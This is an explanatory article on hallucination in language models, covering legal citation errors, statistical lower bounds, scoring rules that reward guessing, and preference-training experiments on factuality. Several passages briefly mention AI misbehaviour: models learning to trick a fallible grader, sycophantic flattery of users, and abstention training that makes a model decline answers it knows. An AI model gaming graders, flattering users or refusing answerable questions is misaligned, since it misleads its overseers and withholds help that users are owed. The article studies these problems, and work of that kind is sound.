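# Reducing hallucination in language models through post-training on detected errors

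## What counts as a hallucination and where a correction can be stored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A hallucination is a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported and shows no sign of doubt. Users, experts and fact-checking programs catch many hallucinations only after a company has released the model. The developer can then train the model on these errors to try to reduce how many it makes, or leave the model unchanged and add a correction to the text it reads before answering.

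Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, counts any output that looks credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to a supplied text. Others also require confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 hallucination papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered its survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from admitted uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters for training. An answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe 1987" gives the reader a reason to check, and a method that penalizes it as heavily as a confident falsehood discourages the model from admitting doubt.

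Courts have documented hallucinations unusually well. By 17 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions that deal with hallucinated material in legal proceedings. In one of the earliest, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side objected, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

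A similar, invented example makes each step of a correction easier to follow. A lawyer asks an assistant for a precedent on luggage lost at sea. The assistant cites *Ostrander v. Kestrel Ferries*, a 2011 appeal decision that held the carrier liable. The citation is correctly formatted and the reasoning is plausible, but the case does not exist. The lawyer searches for it, finds nothing and flags the answer.

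### Four kinds of error

A model may state something false because it never learned the fact, which its training text lacked or mentioned too rarely. It may also have learned the fact wrongly from conflicting or outdated sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that names Dammam, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. In other cases, the model may have learned the fact correctly but still state it wrongly. It may also contradict a text it was given. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome although the source document puts it in Paris. Similarly, a model may invent a detail that the text lacks, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for by asking about a value that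 the supplied document does not contain. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of hallucination into data, training and how people use the model.

When there is no text to check it against, a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model holds the fact. Researchers tell the two cases apart by asking again under other conditions. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) drew six answers to each question from three small models. It counted a fact as known if all six contained the right answer and as missing if none did. When the prompt was changed, for instance by adding a persona or by placing wrong answers to other questions before the real question, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions about known facts. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected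 between 9% and 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 3% at best where the fact was missing.

Larger models seem to lack fewer facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model stores a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing name and having it continue, or by asking about the name right after the passage. They tested recall with four plain questions, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Calderon and colleagues conclude that missing facts call for more or better pre-training, while recall failures call for post-training. This is encouraging for training on detected errors, but developers probably favor Wikipedia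 text, so models may well store a much smaller share of facts about minor court rulings.

Whether a fact counts as missing or known also depends on the test. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer under at least one rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting. By that standard, 62% of the errors they collected from two models were recoverable and 36% were not. The standard is lenient. The median recoverable question was answered correctly on only 17% of its rephrasings for one model and 13% for the other, so some lucky guesses probably counted as knowledge. This kind of test also cannot distinguish a fact learned wrongly from one never learned, since both can produce only wrong answers. Correcting a wrongly learned fact means displacing what the model learned, not just adding the right answer as for a fact it never learned.

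*Ostrander* belongs with the facts the model never learned, except that this case has no true details to learn. The correct statement about it is that it does not exist.

### What training changes

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of writing, and each poor prediction slightly shifts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Facts end up spread across these weights, so there is no single entry an editor could correct. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Its three main methods each use a detected error differently.

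Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a question and an example answer, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to reproduce that answer. For the luggage question, someone would have to write the answer the assistant should have given. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The reply that cites *Ostrander* could be the worse answer in a pair, and a reply that admits to knowing no precedent could be the better one.

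In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores each one, and training shifts the weights toward answers that score well. The grader has to recognize a correct answer but doesn't have to write one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses for a different fault, sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), and used the scores as a reward in training. It also warns that models can learn to trick a fallible grader if a convincing answer gets the reward as reliably as a true one.

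### The correction loop

Correcting a model from its own errors is a cycle. The assistant gives an answer, here the one containing *Ostrander*, and a detector marks the error. The detector here is the lawyer, but it could be a legal expert, a second model that checks claims on the web, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A person or a program then turns the marked error into a training example, which the developer uses to update the weights, or a stored note, which the system places in the model's context (the text the model reads while answering). Finally, the developer asks the luggage question again, in the same words and in others, and also asks unrelated questions to see whether anything else has changed.

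Post-training on detected errors depends on the quality of the detector. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a grading model with web access, which agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more of the real errors than the humans had. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty and found the highest average hallucination score, 0.61 out of 1, on answers in which the model admitted doubt. Confident errors scored 0.54 when no rephrasing could repair them and 0.43 when rephrasing could. A training loop that used such a detector would direct much of its training at honest hedges and could miss *Ostrander*. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes an especially hard case, in which a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

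The developer could correct *Ostrander* in the weights by adding the flagged answer to a set of similar citation errors, training on the set and releasing the new weights. The change would then apply in every conversation, including those with people who have never heard of the case. However, nobody can read the correction in the weights or remove it cleanly. Knowledge editing is a narrower variant that tries to alter the weights for one fact without affecting anything else.

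An in-context correction leaves the model's weights unchanged. The assistant's memory store might contain a note that *Ostrander v. Kestrel Ferries* does not exist, or a retrieval system might search a legal database and give the model the results. Anyone with access can read, edit or delete such a note. The correction works only in conversations where it appears, and only to the extent that the model follows it.

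Models can still hallucinate when they are given source text. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Changing a model's instructions may also have limited effect. After a version of GPT-4o turned out to be sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI withdrew it and adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. The company describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in effect than post-training. That judgment concerns a model's manner and may not hold for a note about a single fact.

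### What a correction may teach

The assistant could learn from the lawyer's flag that *Ostrander* does not exist and that some other decision is the one to cite. Learning this fact corrects only this error and does nothing to prevent the assistant from inventing another case.

Training on the flag could instead teach the assistant to say that it does not know when it has no precedent to offer. Models already seem somewhat able to do this. When Kim and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to their tests, unrecoverable confident errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, and admitted uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. They counted a question as uncertain if the model voiced doubt under even one test condition, so the model may not voice doubt every time. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to abstain by disabling its tools or removing the image a question was about, then rewarding the model for admitting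 that it could not do the task. Too much of this training would also make an assistant decline to cite precedents that it knows.

A third possible lesson is to check before answering, in this case by searching a legal database before citing anything. This could prevent invented cases that nobody has seen yet, and it does not require the model to have memorized the law. But searching takes time, and this approach fails when the model has no database.

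### Reading an error rate

The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. Suppose an assistant writes ten answers of ten claims each, and ten of the hundred claims are false, so the claim-level rate is 10%. If all the false claims are in one answer, the response-level rate is also 10%, but if every answer has one, it is 100%. A lawyer whose brief can fail over a single invented precedent will care more about the response-level rate.

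The response-level error rate depends on both the claim-level rate and the length of the answer. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 5% and ten claims, this is 40%. If training reduces *p* to 4% but answers grow to twelve claims, the claim-level rate falls by a fifth, but the response-level rate is still 39%.

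OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for a released model, tested on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. Error rates also depend on the questions asked, and the flagged conversations were harder than ordinary traffic.

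Abstention can move the figures even more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors without getting more questions right, because it had mostly stopped guessing. The older model would still rank higher on accuracy alone, and a model that never answers would get a perfect score if only errors were counted.

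The same tension appears in a current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79% of questions right. Its net score of 67, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate more than half. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. A low rate is a sign of restraint and a poor measure of how much a model knows.

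### Reach and durability

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. The filed brief still contained seven quotes that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. Correcting *Ostrander* could fail in the same way if the assistant drops that name and invents another. So any correction raises the question of whether it also fixes errors that nobody flagged.

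Where a correction is stored also affects whether it lasts. Developers keep training a model after each fix, and later training may undo a correction stored in the weights. A correction stored as a note stays as written until someone deletes it, but it has no effect in a conversation where the system fails to retrieve it.

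## Theory: which errors training can remove and which remain

Whether training on flagged errors also fixes unflagged ones depends partly on why the model errs. If it lacks a fact that can't be inferred from a general rule, training on other facts will not supply it. Theorists have tried to work out how many errors of this kind a model must make, and whether any training could eliminate them.

### Facts that appear only once

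Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. These facts cannot be worked out from a general rule, so a model that has not read one can only guess it. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

Their argument starts from a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of training documents each state a fact found in no other document, about 20% of further documents would state facts the model has not seen.

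Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text at about that rate on average. Pre-training pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction. If 20% of further text would be unseen facts, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must be statements it has not seen. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous.

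In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. If a million documents about people's lunches contain 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, *M* is 0.20. If there are 100,000 plausible false lunches for every true one, the third term is 0.003, and the last term is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model then writes falsehoods at least 19% of the time. If post-training raises miscalibration to 0.15, the minimum falls to 4%. The lower minimum allows the model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee that it will, since a badly calibrated model can also hallucinate more.

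The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods, and the world does not change. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that the model writes without a prompt. Prompts and errors in the training text would probably raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other departures from their setting could lower it, for instance if reading several facts in one document makes a model less likely to hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it does. It also notes that a weaker version of the bound, with fewer assumptions about unseen facts, becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

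Under these assumptions, nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that usually repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most *M*.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in a controlled setting with statements about films, where a hallucination might credit a real film to the wrong director. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), their simulations confirm that hallucination rises with the share of novel facts in the training set, as the theory predicts. The bound is harder to test on a large commercial model because text can express the same fact in many ways, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that computing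 their measure of calibration is intractable for many models.

The bound does not explain invented court cases like *Ostrander*. Other documents usually cite a published decision, so most decisions appear in the training text more than once. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about books and articles, and suggest that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity to store so many. Training on detected errors may therefore be able to remove this kind of hallucination, since there is no statistical minimum for it. The bound may still apply to obscure rulings that appear in only one document.

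### Writing an answer and judging one

The paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, extends the argument to prompts, "I don't know" answers and all kinds of errors, including misspellings and miscounts. It links writing a valid answer to judging whether a given answer is valid.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. The paper proves that

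writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a mild form of miscalibration: the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

The factor of two comes from comparing the same mistake in both tasks. When the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. The model wrongly rejects true statements when it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements as often, in total, as real text contains them, so the probability missing from the true ones goes to false ones.

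A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test, it gives a wrong birthday at least 19.5% of the time.

Pre-training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training would push the model to make that correction. Post-training optimizes for other objectives, so it doesn't guarantee that δ stays small. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

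*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, derives the earlier result about one-off facts from this link. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. The exact theorem also subtracts a sampling term from this lower bound, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. The term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the bound is close to 20% only when the training set is very large.

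Some errors occur because a model handles a task badly, even though it has the information it needs. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training text, as OpenAI assumes, reasoning removed the error without any new facts.

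The link to judging also suggests why detected errors could be useful. Pre-training text has few labels for what is false, and a flagged error is such a label. OpenAI's paper cites a 2018 result by Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues, who designed a procedure that asks a judge, such as a human, whether outputs are valid and uses the replies to train a model that produces as few invalid outputs as possible. The procedure needs only a reasonable amount of data, but it requires too much computation to be practical. In theory, then, feedback on validity can be informative enough to train such a model, but the result does not carry over to the training methods developers use.

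### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. OpenAI argues that common tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined were graded this way.

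A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer score 1, abstaining score 0 and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

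With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the 2026 version corrects.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case *t* = 0, in which any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining.

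Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question would let a model adjust to it, as a student would in an exam. Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a cautious method, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under right-or-wrong grading, the cautious method lowered all four models' scores by 3 to 13 percentage points. When the question stated a rubric equivalent to a penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores by 0.03 to 0.12 points per question. With penalties of 3 and 9, the models' ordinary answers scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have done better.

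This experiment shows that whether a method for reducing hallucination looks like an improvement can depend on the choice of score. It does not show that changing the leaderboards would change how companies train their models, and nobody has tested that claim about incentives directly. The scoring rule also depends on a model being able to estimate its own chance of being right reasonably well, and the negative scores suggest that these four models were overconfident. Developers can use the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning to test whether training improves that estimate.

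### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no training can eliminate hallucination. The paper treats a language model as a program that always produces an output, and truth as a function that gives each question a single correct answer. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

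The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all models of some class, at every stage of their training, and all possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we instead define the correct answer to each question to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point.

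The argument is valid, but it constructs a truth specifically to defeat the listed models. It does not imply that the facts of law or medicine have this form. The constructed truth is also computable, so some program missing from the list answers every question correctly. Xu and colleagues give more natural examples in which a task needs more computing time than a model has. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet means producing 2^*n* strings, which soon becomes too many for any existing model as *n* grows.

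A model that cannot complete such a list can still decline to try. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem does not cover systems that receive information about the truth from an outside source, such as a database. OpenAI's paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The same paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the direct product of pre-training, because an error-free model has to be badly calibrated.

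The database system is not much use as an assistant, though. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of coverage, meaning how large a class of questions a system can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. Related theorems, which OpenAI's paper summarizes, show a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

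Another reply is that these errors can be very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues this even though it also strengthens the theorem, by constructing one set of correct answers for which every model errs on infinitely many inputs. Suppose, for example, that half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions but gives a false answer only about once in a million conversations. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), the result that errors can be made rare requires training data of sufficient quality and quantity.

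Researchers continue to publish versions of the original argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal construction and concludes that hallucination is pervasive, however large or well trained a model is. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that choose their answers at random and counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it states nothing false, so this version is about the limits of what a model can do.

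The inevitability argument therefore has little bearing on post-training, because it rules out a model that answers every conceivable question correctly, which no developer needs.

### How far do 10,000 corrections reach?

Suppose a model answers a million questions wrongly, and users ask each of them equally often. Users flag 10,000 of the wrong answers. If training corrects those and changes no other answers, the total error falls by 1%, and 990,000 wrong answers remain.

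If training also fixes a share *g* of the unflagged errors, the total error falls by 1 − 0.99 × (1 − *g*):

| Share of unflagged errors that training also fixes | Wrong answers left | Fall in total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990,000 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 980,100 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 891,000 | 10.9% |
| 50% | 495,000 | 50.5% |

At a generalization rate of 1%, the benefit from reducing other errors is already nearly as large as the benefit from correcting the flagged ones. At higher rates, the flagged errors are useful mainly as examples that teach the model to avoid other errors.

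Training can easily create more errors than it fixes, even when the fixes are exact. Suppose the same model answers nine million other questions correctly. Training that makes 0.2% of those answers wrong creates 18,000 new errors while fixing 10,000. The net gain disappears once about one in 900 correct answers becomes wrong.

Exact fixes remove more of the error if users ask some questions much more often than others. Suppose the second most common question comes up half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If the flagged errors are the 10,000 most common, fixing them removes 68% of all wrong answers. A developer can estimate the actual share from the flags, using the birdwatcher's method. Say users send 12,000 reports about 10,000 different questions, and 9,000 of those questions appear in only one report. Then about 9,000/12,000, or 75%, of wrong answers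 concern questions that nobody has flagged, and exact fixes would remove about a quarter of the error. This estimate assumes that users report errors at random, but they miss convincing errors more often, so the unflagged share is probably larger.

How much training generalizes depends on what it teaches. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared two uses of questions on which small Llama and Qwen3 models showed signs of uncertainty. Training harder on the answers to those questions did not change the hallucination rate on other questions, but training the models to abstain on the uncertain ones lowered it and prevented about seven wrong answers for every right answer lost. The first result is preliminary, from a test with 250 questions, but it fits the theory, in which knowing one arbitrary fact does not help predict another.

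Statistical learning theory's formal guarantee of generalization is too weak to be useful here. Gumaan bounds a model's hallucination rate on new questions by its rate on checked ones plus a term that grows with √(*C*/*n*), where *C* measures the model's complexity and *n* is the number of checked questions. With 10,000 checked questions and a complexity of one billion, a modest value for a model with billions of weights, the square root is about 316. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Gumaan acknowledges that such complexity measures are very large for modern models. The bound also requires the checked questions to be a representative sample, so it does not apply to questions collected because users flagged the answers as wrong.

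### Which of the four kinds of error could training remove?

The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could achieve, or what every setting must get wrong. A developer who trains a real model on a batch of flagged errors cannot use the theorems to predict how many examples the model needs, whether it will lose other knowledge, or whether the correction will last through later training. An error that some setting of the weights could remove may persist because ordinary training never reaches that setting.

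Training could most plausibly remove errors in which a model knows a fact but states it wrongly. None of these results sets a minimum for such errors, and recalling stored facts may be a general skill that carries over to questions where no error was flagged.

Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a text in front of it, because a system can compare its answer with the text and discard whatever does not match. The exceptions are texts that require more computation than the model can manage.

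A fact that the model learned wrongly is harder to fix. The bounds assume error-free training text, so they imply little about this kind of error, except that mistakes in the text are likely to make hallucination worse. Changing the weights can correct the error, but someone has to supply the right answer, since the model may be entirely confident in its mistake. Correcting a popular misconception could fix many answers at once, whereas a corrected date of birth fixes only the answers that depend on it. OpenAI's paper notes that post-training has already reduced errors from popular misconceptions.

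Errors about facts the model never learned are the hardest for training to remove. Developers can add such facts one at a time, although training on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more. For arbitrary facts that nobody has flagged, training can only teach the model to admit ignorance or look things up instead of answering falsely. Either would prevent another error like *Ostrander*, but would make the model worse at predicting text, which matters little in an assistant.

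## Experiments with preference training on detected factual errors

Researchers have measured how much language models improve when trained on detected errors, and many have used preference training. This method suits detected errors because a fact-checking program only has to identify the more accurate of two answers, so nobody has to write a correct one.

### From a detected error to a preference pair

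Suppose a developer wants to train the assistant on the luggage question. The assistant writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. A second model splits each answer into claims that can be checked one at a time, such as "*Ostrander v. Kestrel Ferries* is a 2011 appeal decision". A checking program looks up each claim in Wikipedia, on the web or in a legal database, and marks it as supported or unsupported. The answer's score is the share of its claims marked as supported.

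Suppose the answer that cites *Ostrander* makes three true claims about a ferry company's duties and two false ones about the case. It scores 60%. Another answer makes four true claims about those duties and says that the model knows of no precedent, so it scores 100%. The two answers form a preference pair, with the honest one preferred.

Programs do the checking because people are slow and expensive. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Tian and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times, and measures confidence by the share of answers that match the most common one. This method costs little to run, but it cannot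 catch an error that the model repeats every time.

Checkers that do use references mostly err by rejecting true claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a checker that searches the web. Two of them labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Among the claims on which the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If its search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same label as a false one. A model trained on the errors it detects would therefore learn to avoid some true statements.

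### The DPO loss

Most of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. For each pair, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_w* | *x*) ) − log( π_θ(*y_l* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_l* | *x*) ) ] )

and the total loss is the average over all pairs. The symbols have these meanings:

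- *x* is the question, *y_w* the preferred answer (the "winner") and *y_l* the rejected answer (the "loser").
- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, whose weights are θ, writes the answer *y* to the question *x*.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.
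- *β* is a positive number that the developer chooses. With a larger *β*, the loss levels off after a smaller change, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose training makes the honest answer twice as probable as before and the *Ostrander* answer a tenth as probable. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.1 = 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996, and with *β* = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.2996) = 0.555.

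The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the honest answer became half as probable and the *Ostrander* answer a fortieth as probable, the bracket would again be log 20 = 2.996 and the loss would be the same. Other answers would gain the probability that these two lost, and one of them might cite a different invented case. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model hallucinates less, so researchers have to check what it writes.

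### Biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open models from Meta. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and tested the trained models on 59 others. For medicine, they trained on questions about 150 conditions and tested on 50 others. Their main detector was FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia.

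In biographies, the trained Llama-2 had a 58% lower share of false claims than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant version (10.5% instead of 25.2%). In medical answers, the share was 40% lower (21.7% instead of 36.4%). These figures overstate the effect of correcting an existing assistant, because the training started from the raw Llama-2, not the chat version. When Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat, the false share fell by a third for biographies and about an eighth for medical answers.

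With supervised fine-tuning alone, the base model produced 12.2 true and 5.2 false claims per biography. Preference training raised the true claims to 17.1 and cut the false ones to 2.0, so the gain in accuracy did not come from making fewer claims. Human evaluators also found an improvement, rating the accuracy of Llama-1's biographies at 58% before preference training and 85% after it, while FActScore gave 67% and 92%. The answers became plainer and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed the order of the person's life.

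### Helpfulness against accuracy

An assistant also has to follow instructions, which the biography tests don't measure. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on two sets of preference pairs. For the first set, the model itself judged which answer was more helpful. The second set covered only questions that call for facts, and a checker with retrieval picked the most and least accurate of several answers. They tested accuracy on 183 biographies and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 varied instructions.

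| Pairs used in DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 27% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 45% |
| Helpfulness | 50% (the yardstick) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42% |
| Accuracy | 41% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47% |
| Both | 52% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45% |

Training on helpfulness pairs, which favored long, detailed answers, lengthened biographies by 22% and added an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones. Training on accuracy pairs shortened biographies slightly and produced only about 60% of the gain in helpfulness. Combining the two recovered the helpfulness but left accuracy unchanged from the start. The complete FLAME recipe also changes the fine-tuning stage, so that the model learns to answer factual questions from its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones. It reached 48% accuracy and a 51% win rate.

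Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME at the same size, with substitutes for components that its developers had not released. Their version reached 54% accuracy on biographies, higher than Lin and colleagues had reported, but its win rate was only 38%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems real, but the replication did not support the claim that it comes without a loss of helpfulness.

Lin and colleagues also found that training on more accurate text can make a model less accurate. In a pilot with a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, they gave the model retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model to prefer those biographies to its unaided ones, and its accuracy without documents fell from 39% to 24%. Training instead on the model's own unaided answers, ranked by FActScore, raised it from 39% to 42%. Lin and colleagues suggest that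 the retrieved text contained facts the model did not know, so the training taught it to state such details whether or not it knew them.

In the *Ostrander* example, a lawyer might research the luggage question and write an excellent answer that cites a real precedent. Training on that answer could do more harm than training on the assistant's own plainer answer, because it would reward the model for citing cases it has not learned.

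### Training on the false sentences only

Ordinary DPO treats each answer as a unit. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so lowering the probability of the *Ostrander* answer also makes its three true claims less probable. Similarly, training on a preferred answer that is mostly accurate makes any false sentence in it more probable.

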